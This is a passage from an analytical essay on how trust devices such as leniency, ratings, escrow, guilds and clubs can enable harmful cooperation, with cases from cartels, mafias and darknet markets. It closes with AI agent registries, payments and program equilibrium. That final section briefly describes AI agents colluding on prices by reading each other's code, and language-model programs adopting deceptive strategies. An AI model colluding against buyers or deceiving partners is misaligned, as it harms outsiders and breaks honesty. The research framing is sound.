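Prices sometimes rose even when there were fewer cartels. The average price was 4.27 when cartels were legal but 4.70 with leniency and no random detection. Students who colluded under leniency without random detection charged an average of 7.93, compared with 4.87 for those who colluded when cartels were legal. Distrust probably deterred the less committed students and left the cartels most likely to last. Adding a 2% chance of detection lowered the overall average to 3.77. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards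 in Antitrust* (2008), a companion paper that shares some of the data, prices fell to the competitive level when students were rewarded for reporting.

These students were strangers, but the members of the Dutch cartels Jaspers studied had often known each other for years. Such people may be far more than 66% sure of each other. Companies may also get better at using leniency programmes. Marvão (2014), in *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*, found that repeat offenders and their cartel partners received substantially larger fine reductions, which she treats as some evidence that firms learn to play "the leniency game".

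### Leniency that enforces a bribe

Two corrupt officials who hold evidence against each other can threaten to report a partner who cheats, but the threat is weak if the one who reports would also go to prison. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, showed that leniency for those who report can make this threat credible and so make a crime possible.

Suppose a businesswoman pays an official $50,000 for a permit worth $200,000 to her. Each would face a $100,000 fine and lose any gains if convicted, and there is a 20% chance that investigators will find the evidence. If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, she can report him and pay the full $100,000, or stay silent at an expected cost of $20,000, so she will stay silent. The official can foresee this, so he has no reason to deliver the permit, and she has no reason to pay him.

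Now suppose that a leniency programme cuts her fine to $10,000 if she reports the bribe. If the official takes her money and withholds the permit, reporting him now costs her less than staying silent. Her threat to report him is therefore credible, and he does better to issue the permit. Once she has it, she won't report him, because she would lose it. The bribe goes ahead because the programme made her threat credible.

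In general, the threat is credible if

*R* ≤ *αF*,

where *F* is the normal fine, *R* is the reduced fine and *α* is the chance of detection without a report. Any programme that cancels the fine completely meets this condition. Buccirossi and Spagnolo therefore include the American and European cartel programmes among the moderate forms of leniency that could have this side effect.

A government could avoid the problem by keeping the reduced fine above $20,000, but that would give members of long-running conspiracies less reason to report. It could instead pay at least one of the two more for reporting than he or she could expect to gain from the crime. In the example, the businesswoman can expect to keep $140,000 after paying the bribe and allowing for the risk of conviction, so her reward would have to exceed that. Many people object to paying criminals, and large rewards might encourage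 false accusations.

The result applies most directly to one-off deals between people who have no other way to trust each other. They must also create or keep evidence of their own crime, which investigators might find. Buccirossi and Spagnolo proved that leniency can make such deals possible in theory, but didn't measure how often it does. The mechanism is more plausible because the students used reports as revenge, although they did so without leniency and at their own expense.

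### Witnesses against the mafia

Reporting accomplices is more dangerous for a mafioso, who risks his life and his relatives' lives, than for an executive in a cartel, who risks his career. Mafias can therefore deter reporting much more strongly than the experiment did, and leniency is unlikely to work on their members without protection from revenge.

In 1991, Italy introduced a programme for mafia members who testify. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014) compared Italian data from before and after the change and concluded that the programme appeared to deter crime and help prosecutors. Its success also seemed to depend on how efficient the courts were. A mafioso has less to gain from a prosecutor's promise if his case may drag on for years. But after the mafia murdered two leading anti-mafia judges in 1992, Italy also cracked down on it in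 other ways, and in a before-and-after comparison some of the effects of that crackdown can easily be mistaken for effects of the programme.

Even the family-based 'Ndrangheta has produced many witnesses. Dozens of its members testified in 2021 in Italy's largest mafia trial in three decades (Taipei Times, 2021). One described how killers had invited two brothers to a farm in 1988 and murdered them there. Shared knowledge of a murder may keep accomplices loyal for decades, but it also makes them valuable witnesses for a prosecutor. For example, the Camorra boss Augusto La Torre made eight men shoot the same drug dealer, which created eight possible witnesses.

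The trial shows that these bonds can break, but it can't show how many crimes the 'Ndrangheta gave up because its members trusted each other less. Some of the witnesses may have talked only because they already faced long sentences.

### Scrambled ratings and missing parcels

Police can't easily run controlled experiments on criminals, so Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, built a lawful market with similar trust problems and sabotaged it. They analysed data from 392 Americans, recruited online, in 56 markets of three sellers and four buyers. Participants kept their roles for 20 rounds.

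In each round, a seller could produce up to two goods of regular or high quality. A first unit cost 10 points to make if regular and 50 if high quality, and a second unit cost twice as much. Sellers could lie about quality and advertise goods they hadn't made. Buyers took turns choosing from the advertisements, which showed the price, the seller's average rating and the seller's last three ratings. A regular good was worth 30 points to a buyer and a high-quality one 150. After each purchase, the buyer found out what had arrived and rated the seller from 1 to 5.

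The researchers left 14 markets alone. In another 14, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a different one chosen at random. In a third group, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the seller was to blame. The last group faced both attacks. The results are averages for the final ten rounds.

| Outcome | No attack | Ratings scrambled | Deliveries blocked | Both |
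|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 29% | 35% | 9% | 7% |
| Goods sold per round | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Buyers who refused available goods | 25% | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Average earnings per seller | 50 | 38 | 18 | 21 |
| Largest seller's market share | 41% | 47% | 59% | 56% |

Blocking deliveries reduced efficiency (the share of possible gains that traders achieved) by 70%, while scrambling ratings had no statistically clear effect. Buyers' earnings barely changed under either attack, so sellers bore the loss.

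Part of the 70% fall reflects lost goods rather than lost trust, because a blocked parcel is worth nothing to anyone. Gallo and colleagues adjusted the possible gains for the lost goods and still found a fall of 55%. The number of purchases fell by 18%. This is a simpler measure of trust, because buyers had to decide before they knew whether a parcel would arrive.

For outsiders, the number of goods that reach buyers matters more than the traders' profits. If sellers had sent everything they sold, about a third fewer goods would have arrived, mostly because of the blocking itself. Similarly, a bank that cancels stolen cards after a sale protects the cardholders directly and may also turn the buyer against the seller.

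The attack hurt small sellers most. A seller with one sale had a 20% chance of losing it, but a seller with two had only a 4% chance of losing both. Sellers who failed to deliver anything had more trouble selling in the next round, while those who lost one parcel out of two did not. Large sellers therefore kept their customers more easily and grew larger. The police might find one large supplier easier to watch, but that supplier might also become more powerful.

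Repeat trading may explain why false ratings did so little damage. A buyer who has already received good products from a seller doesn't need that seller's ratings. In the markets without an attack, buyers made a purchase 88% of the time when their previous seller had something available and 54% when he didn't. With scrambled ratings, the figures were 89% and 35%.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because buyers in every market could return to a seller they had used before. They also kept using the ratings, even the scrambled ones. Random errors are a fairly weak attack, since four ratings in five were still genuine. Gallo and colleagues suggest that false bad reviews aimed at the best sellers might be more effective. With only 14 markets in each group, the data can't rule out a fall in efficiency of nearly a third.

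With only three permanent sellers, buyers can also learn unusually easily which ones to trust. On AlphaBay, buyers could choose among thousands of sellers, and repeat purchases were a minority of the trade, so false ratings might do more harm there. Real offenders can also turn to escrow and discussion forums if deliveries fail, and a seller with a ruined reputation can open a new account. The experiment allowed none of this. It also dropped about half of its original groups because at least one participant in each didn't finish.

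### AlphaBay and Hansa

Closing a darknet market destroys its ratings and escrow, but the effect on trade is usually brief. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin payments to track trade after 24 markets closed between 2011 and 2019. Police had raided nine of them, and most of the others were exit scams. Total trade across all darknet markets recovered within nine days on average, and half of the recoveries took three days or less.

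Five days after a closure, 85% of the users who would normally have returned were active on another market. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same market, typically the largest still open. Users who moved had traded a median of $3,883, compared with $387 for those who didn't, so a closure mostly discouraged small customers. The users who moved went to another site that also offered ratings and escrow, so the quick recovery doesn't mean that these features were unnecessary.

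In 2017 the police tried to exploit users' habit of moving to another darknet market when one closed. The FBI took AlphaBay offline in early July without announcing it, so users didn't know what had happened. Many of them fled to Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read customers' addresses. On 20 July they closed the site and announced what they had done.

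Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for the effects on Dream Market, the largest survivor. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day, but from July it gained more than 60 a day. The researchers traced the history of 220 vendors who joined in July and August. They linked 131 to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and found no history for the other 89. Only about 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone.

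About two-thirds of the 131 kept both their old name and their encryption key, so customers could still recognize them. After the police revealed that they controlled Hansa, almost no more of its vendors arrived under a known identity, while the number of vendors without a history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of these were experienced vendors who had abandoned their reputations in case the police knew who they were. Starting over would have been expensive, as it was for the vendors who lost their ratings when Evolution vanished.

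Some of the 89 may really have been beginners, though, and Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have moved in any case. The data also end less than two months after the operation. A security firm's survey of the last week of July found that overall sales seemed to have fallen, but listings on some of the remaining sites rose by nearly 30%, according to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*.

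According to ElBahrawy and colleagues' figures, the total value of darknet trade kept growing until late 2018. The Hansa operation may have made vendors more cautious without reducing drug sales for long. It also created an ethical problem that an ordinary closure avoids, because people kept buying drugs through a site the police controlled. Gallo and colleagues raise the same problem about any plan to sabotage an illegal market while leaving it open.

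### LockBit

The operation against LockBit in February 2024 went further in attacking the group's reputation. Like ALPHV, LockBit supplied ransomware to affiliates. Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces took over its website and used it to publish information about the group. Affiliates who logged in saw a message saying that the police had their details.

LockBit opened a new site within a week. In May the agency named the man it believed led the group and said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation. That figure doesn't measure the overall benefit to ransomware victims, because affiliates could take their skills to another group. LockBit survived and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

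The police also reported that LockBit's servers still held data that victims had paid to have deleted. A company that hears this has less reason to pay any ransomware group for a promise to delete its data.

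## Whether the evidence supports a general claim about trust tools

Offenders who lose one guarantor usually look for another, so they clearly value being able to trust each other. The general claim covers more than offenders, because it concerns tools that anyone can use. It rests on three premises:

1. A trust device helps people complete a deal, whatever the deal is for.
2. Private devices add most where courts refuse to help, so people with unlawful deals make up a disproportionate share of those who gain from them.
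3. The parties to a deal don't count what it costs outsiders.

If all of this is true, spreading such devices without conditions will increase harmful cooperation.

The devices can increase harmful cooperation and still do more good than harm. Suppose a new escrow service raises the number of harmful deals from 10 to 30 and the number of harmless ones from 100 to 500. As in the earlier example, each deal earns insiders 60, and each harmful one costs outsiders 150. The 20 extra harmful deals then cost society a net 1,800, but the 400 extra harmless ones add 24,000, so society gains 22,200 overall.

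The premise about courts affects only the size of the increase in harmful deals. Even if lawful and unlawful traders gained equally from escrow, it would still enable some harmful deals, provided that distrust had been preventing them. "Unlawful" also doesn't mean the same thing as "harmful", since courts enforce contracts for work that pollutes rivers.

### Substitutes and survivors

Ratings and escrow give sellers the same reason to deliver illegal goods as legal ones. The number of deals that depend on any one trust tool is harder to determine, because offenders often have others. For example, Dutch builders rigged bids without a mafia, and darknet users moved to another site within days of a closure. In an experiment with scrambled ratings, buyers could go back to sellers they already knew.

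Substitutes such as kinship reduce what a new trust tool adds, but more for some deals than others. A smuggler can trust his cousin without a website. But relatives are limited in number, and a scam gang that needs a launderer in another country may have none there. New tools therefore probably add most to deals between strangers.

Much of the evidence also comes from groups that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose 1,000 gangs form, 800 of them use a guarantor, and 5% of each kind survive, so guarantors make no difference to survival. A researcher who studies the 50 survivors will find that 40 used a guarantor, and may wrongly conclude that guarantors hold gangs together.

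Studies that compare similar people with and without a device are more reliable. Hawks in the Bologna experiment cooperated more when they could punish each other, and students in Rome formed fewer cartels when leniency gave them reason to distrust their partners. Sellers who moved from Evolution to Agora charged less for a while after losing their ratings. These results support the premise that the devices also work for harmful deals. But students may behave differently from criminals, and none of these studies measured how many real illegal deals would disappear without the device.

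Some devices are also less neutral than others. One that records its users' names should attract fewer harmful deals than an anonymous one.

### Who gains most from private enforcement

Suppose 1,000 people sign up with a private guarantor, and 100 of them have unlawful deals that couldn't go ahead without it. The other 900 have lawful deals and need the guarantor only if they can't rely on the courts. Where courts are reliable, few of the 900 need it, so unlawful deals make up a large share of the trade that the guarantor makes possible.

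Where courts are weak, lawful traders need private enforcement too. *Private Order Under Dysfunctional Public Order* (McMillan and Woodruff 2000) drew on surveys in which managers of recently started firms in Vietnam and five countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union said whether they could use the courts to enforce contracts with customers or suppliers. The table combines some of their answers with the example, so only the first column of figures comes from the surveys.

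| Country | Managers who considered courts usable | New lawful deals | New unlawful deals | Unlawful share of new deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 87% | 117 | 100 | 46% |
| Poland | 73% | 243 | 100 | 29% |
| Ukraine | 55% | 405 | 100 | 20% |
| Vietnam | 9% | 819 | 100 | 11% |

People with unlawful deals are 10% of users in every row, but they account for almost half of new deals in Romania and only about a ninth in Vietnam. The premise is therefore most plausible in countries with good courts. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, because many managers who distrusted the courts traded anyway, relying on relatives and long-standing partners. Lawful buyers can also gain from ratings even where courts are good, as in Romania, because suing over a bad $50 purchase would cost more than $50.

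Private and public enforcement can also work together. In the five European countries, managers who trusted the courts found fewer customers through family and friends, but more through suppliers and other business contacts. McMillan and Woodruff conclude that firms use personal ties in place of courts, and business contacts alongside them. A private device that works like business contacts may add the most where courts already work, a possibility the premise doesn't allow for.

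### Lawful insiders and their outsiders

Mafiosi and fraudsters may disregard harm to outsiders simply because they are ruthless. If the cause is instead the arrangement that lets them rely on each other, respectable people with a similar arrangement would sometimes hurt outsiders too.

In the same surveys, managers said whether they would buy from an unfamiliar supplier who charged 10% less than their current one. Only 29% in Vietnam and 38% in the European countries would switch completely, while 19% and 17% would refuse the offer. Some evidence suggests that refusals were more common when the manager had met the current supplier through personal ties. The newcomer lost business because other people had found a safe way to trade without him, not because they had conspired against him. Members of trade associations were 9% less likely to refuse, so not every private arrangement excludes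 strangers.

Trade associations have a different weakness. McMillan and Woodruff warn that firms organized to enforce contracts can use the same organization to collude. In the early 1900s, thirty American firms that cleaned and dyed 70% of the fur pelts used in garments formed an association. To pay less, garment makers had routinely claimed that their pelts came back damaged. Under the association's rules, any member could blacklist a garment maker who didn't pay in full, and the other members would then deal with him only if he paid in advance. The rule discouraged false complaints, but it also let a member who really had ruined the furs demand the full price.

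Every member of that association was on the same side of the sale. An association of both buyers and sellers has more reason to judge disputes fairly, though it can still have outsiders.

### Diamond dealers

The roughly 1,800 members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club include both buyers and sellers, and they handle more than 95% of the diamonds imported into the United States. They often sell to each other on credit. A buyer who disappeared without paying could sell the stones almost anywhere, and a court would have little chance of recovering them.

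Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, describes how the club prevents this, drawing partly on earlier research by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein. Disputes go to a panel of fellow dealers. The club expels a member who doesn't pay what the panel says he owes, and hangs his photograph in its trading hall with a note of the debt. Twenty-two other diamond exchanges around the world put up similar notices. Other dealers are still allowed to trade with him, but doing so would damage their own reputations.

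American courts have often treated an agreement among competitors to boycott another trader as illegal, whatever its purpose. Richman thinks they should instead weigh each boycott's purpose and effects, because this one makes honest trade possible where courts can't. He also describes members using their power against people who had broken no contract.

In 1949, the club resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods. More than 80% of its members at the time were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of victims there. The Justice Department sued in 1952, and the club later pleaded no contest.

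In 1982 the club expelled Martin Rapaport, a dealer whose weekly list of diamond prices had angered members who thought the prices too low. The formal reason was that he had made harsh remarks about diamond investment firms, many of them run by prominent members. Rapaport sued, the Federal Trade Commission investigated, and the club readmitted him in 1986. Bernstein concluded that the industry's sanctions work only when they reflect information the market values. Richman took the case as a warning that established dealers can use those sanctions against an innovator. Richman's reading is more convincing, since the club readmitted Rapaport only after regulators got involved.

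In 2002 a Texas jeweller, Brett Stettner, left a diamond worth at least $1.5 million with a club member, who later refused to return it, claiming it was security for other purchases. The club's chairman, who had his own disagreement with Stettner, testified for the member. The member and the chairman wanted the club's arbitrators to hear the dispute, but a New York court kept the case and ordered the diamond's return.

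A court or government agency intervened each time, which a mafioso's victims can seldom count on. But disputes that reach court leave records, and Richman may have missed outsiders who gave up. The club also depends on the state more than it appears to. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* uses it as an example in arguing that states often help create supposedly private systems of order.

### Merchant guilds

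Medieval merchant guilds had a good reputation among economists partly because of a theory that Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published in 1994. Merchants who travelled abroad risked having their goods seized by the local ruler. If a guild could make all its members boycott a ruler who seized goods, the ruler had a reason not to. More merchants would then visit, and everybody would gain from the trade.

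In *Social Capital and Collusion* (2003), Dessí and Ogilvie found that this theory fits the historical record badly. Most guilds were local associations with no significant foreign trade to protect. Those that did trade abroad often fought each other over privileges, which made trade more dangerous. Boycotts also tended to be incomplete. When the merchants of Pisa stopped trading with Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there.

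Above all, the theory doesn't explain why guilds everywhere held exclusive rights to trade and paid the ruler for them. Dessí and Ogilvie argue that rulers sold these rights because local trade was hard to tax. A tax collector knows more about the trade than the ruler does and can keep part of what he collects. Suppose merchants with a monopoly could earn 100, but a collector would pass on only 70. A guild that pays the ruler a fixed 80 for the monopoly leaves him 10 better off and keeps 20 for its members. Customers pay for both shares through higher prices, and traders outside the guild lose their living.

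To raise the 80, the guild has to collect dues and punish members who cheat. The merchants' ability to act together, which would have supported a boycott, also helped them profit from a monopoly. *Two is Company, N is a Crowd?* (Dessì and Piccolo, 2008) likewise presents local guilds as an efficient way to organize collusion.

In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie accepts that guilds brought the public some benefits but concludes that they mainly enriched their members at the expense of consumers and non-members.

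Guilds are good evidence that lawful insiders can ignore outsiders' losses, but weaker evidence about private trust devices, because the harm depended on rulers who barred competitors by law. Guilds may not have created much trust either. Cochrane (2014) quotes Ogilvie's finding that trade between strangers relied on business practices that were open to all traders and backed by towns and states. Ogilvie also found that guilds usually punished members too lightly to deter them from selling shoddy goods.

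### Clubs and the Nazi Party

Members of a chess club or choir learn whom they can trust, even though the club enforces no contracts. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) counted the clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s and compared the counts with records of people joining the Nazi Party. Between 1925 and January 1933, towns with an above-average density of clubs had 27% more new party members per head than the other towns. The link was strongest before 1929, when the party was small and few people knew a member.

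Something else about a town might have encouraged both clubs and Nazism. To reduce this risk, the three researchers used the number of clubs in the 1860s to predict the number in the 1920s, and still found a strong link with party entry. Towns that had been active in the democratic movement of 1848 tended to have more clubs in both periods, so a long-standing local preference for far-right politics is unlikely to explain the link. The method is valid only if the early clubs affected who joined the party solely through their effect on the number of clubs in the 1920s.

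The effect also depended on local government. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by government stability. The table shows how much party entry rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in club density.

| Where the towns were | Number of towns | Rise in party entry, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable states outside Prussia | 58 | 0.44 |
| Prussia, which was fairly stable | 119 | 0.14 |
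| Stable states outside Prussia | 48 | −0.02 |

Only the figure for unstable states is clearly different from zero. Stable governments may have given people less reason to join an extremist party, and Prussia's government also cracked down on the Nazis' paramilitary units.

The party exploited relationships that people had built for harmless reasons, which is close to what the general claim predicts. But clubs also helped spread the party's message, and the study can't separate that effect from any increase in trust, so it is weak evidence about ratings or escrow.

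### The case for broad gains in cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues accept that cooperation can harm outsiders, but they propose, as a starting assumption, that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to benefit society overall. Cooperative competence includes understanding a partner and making believable commitments. Their hypothesis is compatible with the general claim, because escrow could lead to more harmful deals and still be part of a broad improvement that leaves people better off.

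The first argument is that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often outweigh that harm. Fraud is a clear exception, because a fraud gang can't gain more than its victims lose. But evidence from crime alone can't show how common harmful deals are among everything that better cooperation makes possible.

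Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "broadly distributed" means. Guilds were widespread, but that didn't help the customers they overcharged, who had no part in the agreement. Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, warns that the share of individuals involved in an institution is only one kind of inclusiveness. Even if almost everyone can use a tool, each deal may still leave some people out. Those people could use the tool to organize against a cartel, but a shopper who loses a cent on each loaf has little reason to do so.

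The second argument concerns coercion, since people who can make believable promises can often make believable threats too. Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in cooperation to add up, but if both sides get better at coercion, they expect those gains to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder. They think the gains often cancel out even when the threats are destructive, because each side deters the other, as countries with nuclear weapons do.

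Sicily is a partial counterexample. In Bandiera's model, once every landowner had hired a guard, none had an advantage over his neighbours, but they all still paid the mafia. Threats also cancel out only when both sides can make them. El Salvador's gangs stopped fighting each other and then extorted more money from businesses that couldn't threaten them back.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether commitments that bind several parties, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. If they do, that might reduce threats without protecting outsiders. The lysine producers, for example, held each other to sales quotas without violence to keep prices high.

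Their last argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rival ones. Single cells gave rise to complex organisms, and tribes to cities, states and worldwide trade. Some of the evidence on crime fits this view. Apulia and Basilicata fell behind their comparison region after the mafias arrived, and organized crime takes in only a small share of the world's output.

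Survivorship bias affects this argument too, since cooperative structures that collapsed are easier to overlook. An institution can also last a long time while harming other people, as merchant guilds and the Sicilian mafia did. Courts, states and private arrangements all contributed to the growth of trade over centuries, so that growth can't show what one more escrow service would add in a country where lawful traders can already go to court.

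## Commitment and reputation tools for AI agents

Even fast, honest courts are of little use to an AI agent that pays another program 30 cents for a weather forecast. The agent's owner won't sue over 30 cents and may never learn who runs the other program. Lawful users of agents are therefore in much the same position as the Vietnamese managers who couldn't count on the courts, and have good reason to want private ways of trusting strangers.

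### Registries for agents

The best-documented attempt to meet this need is ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. Authors from Google, Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet maker MetaMask proposed the standard in August 2025, according to Singh (2026), and it went live in January 2026.

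Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, an owner who registers an agent receives a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent's services. Clients can publish scores for that number, which they can later withdraw but not erase. The software rejects scores from the agent's owner. A separate registry is for independent checkers, who might redo the agent's work and stake money on the result. The standard leaves payments to other systems and lets owners transfer their agents' identities.

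*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents, but only about 12,000 had a valid file that named any service. Nobody had yet launched the registry for independent checks on these blockchains.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Valid file and a named service | Reviews | Rated agents with no reviews left after removal of suspect ones |
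|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 16% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 78% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 87% |

To find suspect reviews, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet had first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers with a common source. This test flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. It probably caught some honest ones, since a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. But other evidence also suggests that the reviews are worth little, since at least 98.7% of them on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task.

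Faking a reputation is also very cheap. If an agent has *n* scores averaging *m*, the number of extra scores of 100 that will lift its average to *t* is

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*),

rounded up. An agent with four scores averaging 80 would need four fake ones to reach 90. On Base, where a review typically costs $0.0027, that comes to about a cent. Destroying a reputation can be cheaper still, because the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

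A separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarizes, likewise found many registrations but little activity behind them.

### Payments and escrow

Several companies have built payment systems for agents. Google's AP2 lets a merchant check that a user authorized an agent's purchase. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets people buy things inside a conversation with an AI assistant. Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). Coinbase's x402 is the most widely used system.

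When an agent requests a paid resource under x402, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then puts the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The financial firm Galaxy points out that facilitators never hold the money. x402 by itself is therefore not escrow, and the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver.

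Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol includes a form of escrow. Dune's *Agentic payments* describes sessions in which money sits in escrow on a blockchain while the parties meter the service elsewhere. This protects a seller against a buyer who runs out of money, but metering doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, and traced where the money came from and where it went. In 21% of payments, wallets paid themselves or money circulated within a closed group. Three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. Trade between independent parties came to at most $20.3 million, and only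 $187,861 demonstrably reached a seller in the main public catalogue.

Even an independent payment may come from an ordinary script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed about half as unlikely to be commerce. Of the rest, between 0.6% and 7.5% (about $150,000 to $1.9 million) looked like the work of AI agents. Hodge assumed that an agent pays varying prices, so this range may miss agents that keep buying the same thing. But even the higher figure is less than 1% of Silk Road's sales, and so far agents trade too little with each other to test how these tools affect outsiders.

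### Smart contracts and two early warnings

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. A developer describes an example in *ERC-8004*, a public discussion of the standard. A client puts payment for a computing job in escrow, and the worker locks up collateral and returns a result. Anyone can challenge the result during a set period. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a job of 4 billion steps. The contract checks that step, so neither side has to trust a human referee, and the loser forfeits the collateral.

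Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi showed in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016) that offenders could use smart contracts to pay for certain crimes, such as leaking a secret. The contract would release the money once it received proof that somebody had carried out the crime. The person offering the money and the person earning it could be strangers, and neither could cheat the other.

Ten years later, the largest known illicit markets still rely on people to judge disputes. Huione and Xinbi took deposits in cryptocurrency, but their staff decided who was right. A likely reason is that software can check a password or a calculation but can't tell whether a parcel contained cocaine or why a launderer's bank account was frozen. AI agents trade mostly in data and computing, which software can often check, so the warning may apply better to them than it has to human offenders.

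Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He argued in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019) that a shared ledger can help sellers collude. It lets them see more of each other's business, which makes it easier to catch a cartel member who secretly cuts prices. But in their model, smart contracts also help newcomers compete, because a seller with no reputation can promise an automatic refund if delivery fails. Prices could therefore rise or fall. They suggested keeping the people who maintain the ledger separate from the sellers who use it.

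The lysine producers had to phone their sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto, and some lied. On Base, anyone can look up what a known wallet has received. Ling and colleagues traced $415,765 into one operator's wallet and found that 98% of it went back to the wallet that had funded the operator's customers. A rival could trace payments the same way, although a seller could hide a discount by taking payments through a wallet not publicly linked to the business. Neither Ling and colleagues' analysis nor Hodge's tests Cong and He's warning, because both asked whether x402 payments were genuine, not whether sellers were fixing prices.

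### Programs that read each other's code

An agent could also earn a partner's trust by showing its code. Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. The table gives seller A's profit first and seller B's second.

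| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A prices low | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Whatever seller B does, seller A earns 20 more by pricing low. The same is true for B, so both price low and earn 30. Now suppose each seller lets a program set its price, and the program prices high if the other seller's program has identical code and low otherwise. When both sellers use this program, both earn 50. If A switches to any other program, B's program prices low, and A can earn at most 30. The same is true for B, so neither seller gains by switching and the high prices are stable.

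Together the sellers earn 100 instead of 60, a gain of 40. If buyers lose 60, society is worse off by 20, so this is harmful cooperation. The sellers don't need scorecards or racketeers to sustain it. A lysine producer who broke the agreement could profit until the others noticed, but here the other program reacts before the first sale. Collusion isn't inevitable, though, because two programs that always price low are also stable.

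The identical-code rule is fragile because one extra space in A's program would make B's program price low, even if the two programs would otherwise behave identically. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) therefore studies programs that run a copy of the other program to see what it does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two such programs cooperate if each can search through long enough proofs.

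Real programs are harder to read than these examples suggest. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the most successful entries ignored it. Language models can now write and interpret such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that the models' programs included deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

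A modern agent's behaviour also depends on a huge model whose inner workings its developer usually keeps secret. The agent's owner would have to prove that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents may know only that they come from the same family of models. Partial knowledge may still matter, since the programs in their simulations cooperated more as they learned more about each other.

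Another drawback for sellers who want to collude is that the code records their agreement. The vitamin cartel told its members to destroy their minutes, but a program that sets a high price only for an identical partner contains the terms of the cartel agreement, and any authority that obtained the code could read them.

### Predictions from the crime cases

If criminal markets are a good guide, several things should happen as trade between agents grows.

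| Prediction | Basis in the crime cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deals increase along with useful ones | Ratings and escrow give a seller reason to deliver whatever the goods are | Harmful deals don't increase where an open escrow service spreads, compared with similar places without one |
| Users whom other services refuse arrive early | Drug dealers and launderers had no court or card company to turn to | Banned sellers are no more common among early users than among later ones |
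| Large deals between strangers need deposits or escrow | On AlphaBay, escrow increased sales only above about $1,100 | Strangers regularly make large deals on ratings alone |
| Reputations move when a platform closes | Many AlphaBay sellers kept their names and encryption keys | Well-rated agents have to start again as unknowns |
| Whoever holds the escrow becomes the point of control | Evolution's operators stole the deposits, and the authorities seized Xinbi's wallets | Trade continues at the same level after the main escrow holder closes, without moving to another |

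The prediction about harmful deals concerns their number, which can rise even while their share falls.

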